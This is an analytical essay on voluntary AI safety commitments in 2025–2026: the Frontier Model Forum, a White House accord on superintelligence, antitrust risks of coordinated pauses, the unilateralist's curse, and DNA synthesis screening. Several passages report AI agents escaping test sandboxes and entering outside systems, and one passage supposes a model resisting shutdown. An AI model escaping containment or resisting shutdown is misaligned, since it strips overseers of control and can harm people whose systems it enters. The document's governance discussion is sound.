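In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's public models and published the results. The two were competing for customers at the time, which suggests that companies can inspect one another without merging or giving up their secrets.

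The main standing channel between AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum publishes technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice, and in 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The six members averaged 74% in Wang and colleagues' study, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership itself accounted for only a point or two out of 30, so it explains little of the gap. The gap may exist because more careful companies join, or because richer ones do. Outsiders see little of what the members tell each other, so they don't know how well the channel works.

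### Cheap promises and expensive ones

The table sets some of these promises beside a rough judgement of what it takes to keep them.

| Promise | Burden on the company | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Report a model's capabilities | Almost none, and it helps sales | All 16 White House signatories did so |
| Publish a safety framework | Staff time | 11 of 20 Seoul signatories had a finished one by March 2025, and one had a draft |
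| Publish safety results at release | Sometimes a delay of days or weeks | Usual among the leaders, but late for some major models |
| Give government testers early access | Some delay and some risk to secrets | Two of the 16 had formal American agreements by the end of 2024 |
| Protect model weights from theft | Heavy spending and slower research | Mostly unknown, because few companies disclose it |
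| Stop development if safeguards are inadequate | Possibly months of delay and the loss of a lead | No public case by mid-2026, and four leading companies weakened the promise |

Companies have generally done worse at keeping promises that demand more of them, as critics of voluntary agreements predict. But the least demanding promises, such as publishing a document, are also the easiest to check, so some of the difference may reflect what outsiders can see. The promise to stop is untested as far as anyone outside the companies knows, because no model is known to have triggered it.

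An important exception came in 2026, when Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public because the model was skilled at cyberattacks. In June the company released a successor with stronger safeguards, Fable 5, which the US Commerce Department ordered suspended within days on national security grounds. Holding back its best model must have reduced Anthropic's sales, but the company restricted only the model's release and could keep using and improving it.

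Companies therefore sometimes accept a real loss for the sake of safety, but they have been unwilling to commit in advance to a loss of unknown size while their rivals remain free of any commitment. This is a serious problem for an agreement, because rivals need to know beforehand what a company will do.

### A record of delays

Much of the evidence needed to determine whether AI companies have kept their safety promises is probably in their own files. For every major model since 2023, an auditor could compare when the model was commercially ready, when the safeguards required by the company's framework were ready, and when the company released the model. Suppose a model was ready on 1 March and its safeguards on 1 June. A release in June would mean that the company had kept its promise by waiting three months. A release in March, justified by a new reading of the threshold, would suggest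 that the promise did not constrain the company. Anthropic already plans to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year, and the review could include these dates.

The auditor should also note when each company loosened its rules. Changes that came at scattered times and followed new evidence about risk would suggest that the companies were learning. If the changes tended to come in the weeks before a model would have broken the old rule, the flexibility that supporters of voluntary agreements admire would be the main thing weakening those agreements.

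A company's past record cannot show whether it would keep a promise to stop once that promise applies. The test would come if an independent evaluator found that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold while adequate safeguards were months away and a rival was close behind. If the company stopped without being legally required to, that would be the evidence the voluntary view most lacks. If companies stopped only where a regulator could fine them, that would support the mixed view. If a company carried on because a laboratory in another country had not stopped, national law would not have been enough either.

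## May rivals agree to slow down, and did they in 2026?

A company that will slow down only if its rivals do has to find out what they intend, and the easiest way is to ask them. Such conversations are suspect under competition (antitrust) law, because rivals who agree to produce less usually harm their customers. On 12 September 2026, leaders of four AI companies publicly endorsed a slower pace of development, and six days later four of the companies' customers sued them.

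### From an escaped model to a lawsuit

The best-known security failure of that summer involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it away from outside systems. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other people's systems, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

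Amodei published his call to slow down at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports when the replies came. About an hour later Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote that "Dario is right", although he had not joined earlier industry calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details still needed work.

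None of these replies named a speed limit, a starting date or a model that a company would hold back. Altman's one definite promise was that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting embedded evaluators. He also said the shift towards safety would have a cost but be worth it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. On 14 September Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

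As ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported it, Altman's remark was that the company did not need to wait before addressing AI safety. Any company may lawfully do that by itself, so the remark is less defiant than it may sound. Lehane's remark is harder to read as describing companies acting separately, though companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down.

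On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, so that subscribers would get less for their money. They do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) or to companies asking the government for regulation (AP, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

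Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI's agents had escaped a sandbox again and that the company was pausing training for a second time.

### What the accord contains

Three days later, six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump: Amodei, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

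1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
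4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Large companies check their financial accounts in much the same way, but financial auditors can compare the accounts with detailed accounting rules. Nobody has yet written equivalent rules for frontier AI. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so their auditors may eventually have firmer rules to apply.

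The accord sets no limit on the pace of development and no penalty for a company that ignores it. It also set no deadline, though the signatories have since added a few dates. An auditor could find that a company's controls worked perfectly while its models improved faster than ever, and the company would still have complied. The signatories acknowledged in the accord that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

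Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, calls self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure".

The accord is nevertheless the clearest voluntary agreement of the autumn, because six rivals signed the same text. They agreed to check their models but did not agree to slow down. This made the accord easier to sign and much safer legally, since promising to hire an auditor does not commit a company to selling less.

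### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no security incident had prompted the delay and the company would extend it if necessary, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing the frontier to projects such as alignment, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

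Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gave a median estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days.

The two assessments are compatible, because Amodei was describing what Anthropic gives up and the forecasters were estimating what the world gains. As a simplified example, suppose Anthropic would reach a dangerous capability two weeks before its nearest rival. If Anthropic waits six weeks and the rival does not wait, the rival gets there first and the world gains only two weeks. If Anthropic was not going to be first, the world gains nothing from its waiting. If every leading company waited six weeks, the world would gain the full six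 weeks.

The forecast therefore supports an agreement but gives little reason to rely on one company's example. It measures the benefit in days, which leaves out what a hundred engineers working on alignment may accomplish. Better security could also prevent theft of the model, which would matter more than a difference of a few days.

The delay is still the most impressive thing any company did that autumn. Anthropic had said in February that it could not commit to waiting while its rivals continued, but in November it waited, less than two weeks after its shares began trading. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but adds that circumstances sometimes force a company to act in ways that are not obvious. Outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether the training run would have been ready in November.

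OpenAI's actions are harder to interpret. Both of its training pauses followed its own security failures, and the first came almost four weeks before Amodei's essay, so neither was a response to his proposal. Altman also said OpenAI had too much safety work to go public in 2026. But the company introduced a range of more autonomous products on the day Brockman signed the accord, and Basu mentions reports that it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

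The table compares what the four companies in the lawsuit said about slowing down with what they are known to have done. All four also signed the accord.

| Company | What its leaders said | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The industry should slow down, with outside checks | Began working with embedded evaluators, delayed pretraining, and adopted a 14-day wait before using new frontier models for capabilities research |
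| OpenAI | It agreed on pacing and would admit evaluators | Paused training twice after its own security failures |
| Google | Amodei's direction was correct | Worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, by Lehane's account, but no known delay |
| SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | No known delay |

No company is known to have delayed a model because another company did.

### What competition law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A company that decides entirely on its own to slow down has made no agreement, so it does not break this rule.

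Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, meaning that no justification can save them. For example, if three bakers agree to bake less bread to raise the price, a court will not consider the argument that the town eats too much bread. If the bakers agree on a method for keeping mice out of the flour, the court will weigh the agreement's effects on competition and probably allow it.

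A joint pause in AI development could look like either agreement. Nicholas Felstead of the Center for Law & AI Risk warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that such a pause is, in form, a promise among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. If a court saw it as a limit on output, the companies would lose, and they could not argue in their defense that the pause made anyone safer.

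Felstead quotes *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case in which the Supreme Court said that judges ordinarily condemn output limits as illegal per se. The court instead applied the rule of reason to the limits on televised college football in that case, because a sports league cannot exist unless competing teams agree on some things. The college association still lost. AI companies could similarly argue that no company can provide a verified pause alone, but the comparison is strained because they sell models, not pauses.

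They might also lose under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society whose ethics code banned competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had bought nothing from them. He may be right, but a company's lawyers would be wary of testing this in court. A defendant that loses pays three times the damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to.

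European law is, if anything, more explicit, because the EU treaties prohibit agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

### Four versions of a coordinated pause

The legal risk depends on how companies arrange a pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out the most detailed scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under their scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers are told so that they can pause work on similar models. Researchers then study the danger and find safeguards, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

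Company A might discover that its new model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus while Company B is building a similar model that has not failed any test. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what would make Company B stop.

**Public pressure.** In the purely voluntary version, Company B decides for itself whether to pause. Felstead sees little legal risk because there is no agreement. But little stops Company B from continuing if it thinks it would lose the lead by pausing.

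In **a contract between developers**, Company B promises its competitors that it will stop. This version is much more useful to Company A because it can plan on that promise, but it also gives a plaintiff a signed document. Felstead sees a significant risk that a court would condemn the contract as per se illegal.

Under a shared-auditor arrangement, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend because the companies make no direct promises to each other. But Company A's failed test still restricts what Company B can produce, and courts have treated separate contracts as evidence of an agreement among competitors before. In the 1990s, Toys "R" Us made individual deals with toy makers to keep popular toys out of discount warehouse clubs. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that these deals amounted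 to an agreement among the toy makers, because each had joined on the understanding that its competitors would too. Companies that joined an AI pause only because their rivals had joined would have a similar problem.

A binding statute would require Company B to test its models and to pause. A company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with anyone, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the one Congress is least likely to adopt soon.

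As Felstead points out, the features that help a pause to hold, such as verification and consequences for a breach, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. Current American law therefore favours promises too loose to rely on. This is a problem for the voluntary view and a new argument for the mixed view, because a statute would remove the legal risk and supply the missing penalty.

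Everything that companies did about pace in the autumn of 2026 was purely voluntary. The accord's outside auditors could in principle serve as a shared auditor later, but they have no power to trigger a pause.

### How strong is the lawsuit?

The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* argue in their complaint that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that he knew the conduct was legally risky, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as proof of intent.

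This theory is plausible. In 2016 a federal judge let passengers proceed with a lawsuit accusing four large American airlines of limiting seats to keep fares high. Their evidence included airline executives' public praise of "capacity discipline". Two of the airlines later settled for a total of $60 million without admitting wrongdoing.

But the airline passengers could point to a specific restriction on a measurable product. The AI subscribers have to explain what the companies agreed to, and the public statements contain very little detail. Musk wrote that Amodei was right, and Hassabis endorsed a direction but left the details open. Under the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just that competitors behaved alike. Here the competitors have not behaved alike, since only Anthropic is known to have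 delayed a model for the sake of pacing.

The plaintiffs must also show a loss by persuading a court that, without the alleged agreement, the companies would have given subscribers better models for the same price. If they succeeded, the damages could be large. In a hypothetical case where ten million subscribers each lost $1 of value a month for six months, the loss would be $60 million, which the law would triple to $180 million. Proving the actual loss would be hard while new models kept appearing.

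Lehane's remark seems to me the best evidence the plaintiffs have. If a judge lets the case continue, the plaintiffs could demand records of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind discussed during those weeks. Evidence that they discussed how to stop agents escaping from sandboxes would help the defence, but a draft timetable for releasing models would greatly help the plaintiffs. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

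A weak legal case can still discourage companies from making an agreement. OpenAI became a defendant four days after Altman said it would not wait for permission. Any lawyer advising a fifth company on whether to join the next public statement would have mentioned this.

### Waivers, guidance and suspicion

Sacks, a presidential adviser, dared the companies to slow down voluntarily, but his remark gives them no legal protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up petrol prices. The companies claimed that federal officials had known and approved, but the Court held that only Congress could authorise such an arrangement. The accord's signatories could not count on Trump's signature to protect a limit on pace either.

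FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said on 15 September that, in his personal view, everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, since both could protect them from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would go considerably further than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Hanley and Rao have argued that an exemption is a ruse.

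Two earlier cases partly support the sceptics. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing, from 1953 onwards, not to compete in developing pollution-control equipment. The companies, which had presented their cooperation as a joint effort against smog, settled without admitting guilt. In the 1980s makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with their own recruits to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. They won by four votes, and the Supreme Court later refused them immunity from antitrust law.

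Those companies were protecting old products or avoiding an expense. Anthropic and OpenAI are offering to delay their own best products, which would be a poor way to exploit customers if rivals remained free to overtake them. Exploiting customers this way would make more sense if the agreement covered everyone capable of overtaking them, but a good pacing agreement would need the same coverage. The list of signatories is therefore not enough to distinguish an honest slowdown from a cartel. More informative signs are whether prices rise, whether newcomers can join on equal terms, and whether the companies use the time for safety work.

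Felstead opposes a general exemption too. He proposes that the Justice Department and the FTC issue guidance on when they would judge a pause by its effects instead of condemning it outright, with conditions to stop companies from using safety as cover for ordinary collusion. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them.

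Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also preferred guidance to an exemption. Several suggested that companies ask for a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would currently challenge a specific plan. One expert worried that if officials traded competition against safety, they might start weighing other social goals too. Another, who thought developers had already shown that they lacked the right incentives, wanted regulation in advance instead. The Chamber represents businesses and chose the contributors, so their answers are informed opinion and not a survey of the profession.

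Guidance describes what federal agencies intend to do, but it does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like those in *Buist*. It would mostly help by making judges more comfortable with the conduct.

Companies may already have more freedom to coordinate under antitrust law than the argument about waivers implies. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes to coordination offer different degrees of protection and oversight. One precedent is the sharing of information about cyber threats, which is similar to sharing findings about a dangerous capability. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that companies could normally share cyber threat information without violating antitrust law, and the next year Congress added a specific exemption.

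A joint limit on training is a bigger step, but there is a legal way to do that too. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors in response to a threat to national defence. Companies that follow such an agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials must supervise the meetings, and the attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The Trump administration could therefore probably protect a narrow pacing agreement without a new law, though it has shown no sign of wanting to.

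The enforcers have not ruled out every safety collaboration. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. That is reasonable, because the companies have not settled on a plan that anyone could evaluate. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman described to OpenAI's employees three proposals that the industry had discussed.

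### An agreement, or the start of one?

Six of the companies agreed in 2026 to a common system of controls and audits, and two promised to admit embedded evaluators. The companies issued only parallel statements about the pace of development, and Anthropic then slowed down by itself. I would call this a fairly small start. The statements were too vague to restrain anyone, and probably also too vague to be illegal.

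It is much less clear whether competition law prevented a firmer agreement or gave the companies a respectable excuse not to make one. The companies could find out by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter on a modest written plan. Under such a plan, each company might postpone its next frontier training run by 60 days if an independent auditor found that any participant's model had crossed a defined danger threshold. The plan would not cover prices, would expire after a year and would be open to any developer that accepted the same terms.

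If the department approved the plan and the companies signed it, that would suggest the law had been a real obstacle, and one that governments could remove fairly easily. If the department approved it but the companies still hesitated for other reasons, the problem would be their incentives, and supporters of the voluntary view would have lost their best excuse for the vagueness of 2026. If the department refused, the companies' remaining options would be unilateral restraint or a statute.

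Rivals' training schedules would provide a second piece of evidence. Anthropic's delay ends in January at the earliest, and evaluators at OpenAI could record whether that company postpones a comparable run without an accident forcing it to. Google and SpaceXAI would need to admit evaluators before anyone could check this there. If even one rival waited for a similar period, Anthropic's example would have had the effect Amodei says such examples can have. But Anthropic would have good reason not to try it again if all of them used the six weeks to catch up.

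## What happens when some laboratories do not join?

Only six companies, all American, signed the White House accord. Chinese developers, most companies that release their models openly, and privately funded biologists can carry on as before. An outsider is a laboratory or person that could do the dangerous work but has not joined the agreement. How much an outsider matters depends on the kind of harm the work can do.

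### Harms that add up, and harms from a single violator

Chemicals that damage the ozone layer do harm roughly in proportion to the amount released. If 99 out of 100 equally polluting factories stop releasing them, about 99% of the damage stops, and the world can tolerate the one that refuses. The risk from He Jiankui's experiment was also limited, because it fell on three children and perhaps their descendants.

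Foresight Institute recalls that in 2015 the American military's Dugway Proving Ground accidentally sent live anthrax to laboratories in eight states. Anthrax hardly ever spreads between people, so the mistake endangered only those who came near the samples. If the parcels had contained a new airborne virus that spreads between people, one laboratory's mistake could have spread it to every country.

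AI-assisted fraud grows with the number of careless developers, and a country can tolerate some of it. A powerful model that escaped its developer and resisted shutdown might be a disaster even if every other developer had been careful. An agreement among most developers would reduce fraud but might not prevent such a disaster.

### The unilateralist's curse

A laboratory outside the agreement can do great damage without meaning to. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a group of people who each want to take an action only if it is good for everyone. Each can act without the others' consent, and each judges the action independently, with some chance of error. The unilateralist's curse is that a harmful action will happen if even one of them mistakes it for a good one.

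Suppose n laboratories could carry out a harmful experiment, and each independently goes ahead with probability p. The chance that one laboratory holds back is 1 − p, and the chance that they all do is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each laboratory independently has a 1% chance of making a disastrous choice, the chance that at least one does so is about 5% for 5 laboratories, 63% for 100 and 87% for 200. Repeated decisions raise the risk in the same way, so five laboratories that each faced 20 such choices would also have a 63% chance of making at least one disastrous choice between them.

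Bostrom and colleagues derive p from the quality of people's judgement. In their model, each person's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error, equally likely to be too high or too low. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, each person has a 16% chance of thinking the project worthwhile. With only four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%. The average of their estimates would make the project look worthwhile only about 2% of the time, but the most optimistic person decides whether it goes ahead. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the same problem at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

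The introduction of wild rabbits to Australia is a historical example. Many people could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm".

A laboratory that knows about the unilateralist's curse can demand stronger evidence before it acts. In one version of the model, each of four people should go ahead only if the estimated benefit is at least one standard deviation above zero. They don't need to talk to one another, but they need to know roughly how many others could act. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* likewise argues that the curse doesn't affect every kind of agent.

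Another remedy is to let the group decide. Bostrom and colleagues cite the moratorium before Asilomar as an example. National laws can enforce a group decision within a country, but the most permissive country then determines whether the work goes ahead anywhere. Researchers who abandon a project because they think it dangerous may also lose the ability to do it, so a vote limited to those still able to do it would be biased towards going ahead. Mirror life could one day pose this problem, since some of the people most worried about it are biologists who gave up work on it.

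The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. If an agreement needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic party can block it. Anthropic's policy is to match its competitors' precautions only if all of them are careful, so it has this weakness.

One objection is that people who defied the majority have often done a lot of good, and one reply to the paper is titled *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They answer that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. They add that the curse may have helped to offset scholars' past tendency to defer too much to authority. I find the objection persuasive for ideas and documents, which others can dispute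 afterwards, but not for a pathogen, which nobody can take back once it is released.

### Can the other 99% contain the damage?

If 99% of laboratories comply, as *Gaming the Future* imagines, one laboratory in a field of 100 will still break the rules. If that laboratory can cause a catastrophe, safety depends entirely on defences against it.

A good defence would greatly reduce the risk. If each of 100 laboratories had a 1% chance of going ahead, the chance of disaster would be 63% without any defence. It would fall to about 10% if the other laboratories could stop 90% of violations before they did serious harm, and to 1% if they could stop 99%.

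Defenders do best when they notice the danger early and can spread a remedy faster than the harm spreads. This is often possible with software, because a company can send a fix to millions of computers within days. By contrast, Australia still has wild rabbits long after Thomas Austin released his in 1859, even though Australians have vastly more resources than he had and have tried fences, poison and an imported virus.

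Pandemics are hard to defend against. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from the think tank Institute for Progress, calls the Covid-19 vaccine rollout the fastest in history. Even so, low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. Defences against a worse disease would probably have to be in place before anyone released it.

Foresight Institute hopes that people can sometimes prepare this far ahead. For instance, engineers will probably be able to simulate machines built atom by atom well before they can make them, which would leave time to design protections. There may be a similar delay before anyone can make mirror bacteria. The 99% claim is most plausible for dangers like these, if people use the time and a defence exists, and least plausible for a pathogen that an ordinary laboratory could already make.

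### How DNA makers check an order

Suppliers can restrain laboratories outside an agreement by refusing to sell them what they need. IFP says that almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA. With research partners, it assessed more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising.

The manufacturer can check both what was ordered and who ordered it. Software first compares the sequence with databases of genetic material from dangerous organisms. The American health department's guidance, which ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acids* summarises, covers any sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, whether or not the organism is on an official list. Many legitimate scientists study pathogens, so a match is not automatically refused. Staff check the customer's institution, past publications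 and any sanctions, then decide whether the order makes sense. If it doesn't, they can refuse it and alert the authorities.

Five companies agreed on a common version of these checks when they founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. They had consulted the FBI and other American departments for more than three years, according to their announcement, *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. Under the protocol, members compare the complete sequence of every gene order with a database of regulated pathogens. They also check customers, keep records for eight years, refuse suspicious orders and report them.

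GEN, a biotechnology trade magazine, reported at the time that the founders made 80% of all synthetic genes. The consortium still put its share at about 80% when it announced an update to the protocol (SynBioBeta, 2018). The American Enterprise Institute's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) puts the consortium's share at "the majority" of the world's capacity.

Those figures make the agreement look more complete than it is. The consortium had 23 members in 2022, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), while IFP counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA. If membership has not grown much, nearly nine in ten of these companies are outside the agreement. Some of them screen anyway, but a person trying to avoid the checks needs only one supplier that does not, so the number of companies that screen matters more than their share of sales.

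Membership is also a weak guarantee of good screening. EBRC notes that a company has to demonstrate its screening when it joins but does not have to pass another test. IFP concludes from independent tests, one of them much disputed, that screening across the industry is still too weak to stop a determined person.

### Why careful suppliers lose business

A company that screens orders has to charge for the work or absorb the expense, and some customers must wait while staff check them. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers (2026)*, which discusses a paper by Jacob Beal and Tessa Alexanian, explains that less scrupulous competitors can then offer lower prices and faster service.

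Checking sequences is cheap, and free software exists for it, but checking customers takes longer. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. These costs are small, but a supplier gets almost no private benefit from paying them. There is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, and without good records investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to its maker. British research that IFP cites estimates that society would gain £3.50 for every £1 spent on mandatory screening, but none of that gain would go to the supplier.

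This is why some DNA makers want a law. Jason Gammack, who runs one of them, Ansa Biotechnologies, wrote an article titled *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. A law that applied to every company would stop careful companies from losing orders to careless ones.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) tries to make screening easier and more consistent. It offers free, open-source screening software and brings companies and other experts together to strengthen existing standards. This helps small suppliers that want to screen but can't afford to design their own systems. IBBIS cannot compel unwilling suppliers to screen, but legislators can use its standards when writing laws.

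### How many suppliers are enough?

IFP argues that careful suppliers can reduce the risk even if some others are careless. It worked with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande on a model in which a bad actor may be deterred, refused, or caught after placing an order. In the model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% of suppliers achieved almost nothing, but the benefits grew quickly above 50–60%. IFP concludes that 70–80% coverage would meaningfully reduce the risk.

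The reasoning holds only if the bad actor does not know which suppliers screen. IFP compares this to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped American police recover stolen cars. Fewer than 2% of cars had one, but thefts fell sharply because thieves could not tell which cars did.

Even if suppliers met IFP's targets, screening would still rely heavily on deterrence. If 80% of suppliers screen orders, 90% of those recognise a dangerous one, and the buyer picks a supplier at random, the order has a 28% chance of getting through. If only 20% screened, the chance would be 82%. This is a big improvement, but 28% is far too high for a possible pandemic unless most bad actors are deterred from trying or a refusal leads quickly to an investigation.

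The comparison to a car thief is also imperfect. A professional thief steals many cars, so a small risk of being caught each time adds up, while someone planning a single attack takes fewer such risks and may not fear prison. IFP is right that partial coverage has value, but its model may overstate how much it would deter the most dangerous people.

Under a voluntary agreement, publicising which suppliers screen also helps a bad actor work out which ones don't. But companies like to advertise good behaviour, and Amodei's race to the top depends on customers noticing it. A law that covers a whole country largely avoids this conflict, because a buyer must assume that any supplier there may be screening.

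### The protein designers' promise

Customers can also put pressure on suppliers. In March 2024 more than 90 scientists who use AI to design proteins published voluntary commitments, which others signed later. The signatories promised to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that meet the industry's screening standards. They also promised to avoid research likely to cause overall harm, to assess the risks of their AI systems and to report worrying practices.

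Most of the promises are hard to check, but the last one has a practical effect if enough people keep it, because it gives suppliers a reason to screen. Scientists can also keep it easily, since many large suppliers already screen. However, someone with bad intentions would not sign, and a supplier that doesn't screen can survive on customers who don't ask questions. The promise could change such a supplier's behaviour only if signatories provided a large part of its income.

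Baker has since gone beyond a voluntary promise by joining Altman and others in asking Congress to make screening compulsory for synthetic DNA and the machines that produce it, and to require companies to keep records. Their open letter of June 2026 was printed in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories praise the large suppliers that already screen voluntarily. They take the mixed view, treating that record as evidence that a law would be practical.

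### From a code to a law

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new national policy on screening, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with a system verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

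NIST will also test suppliers instead of relying on their own assurances, which corrects the main weakness of the consortium's membership rule. A researcher who violates the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

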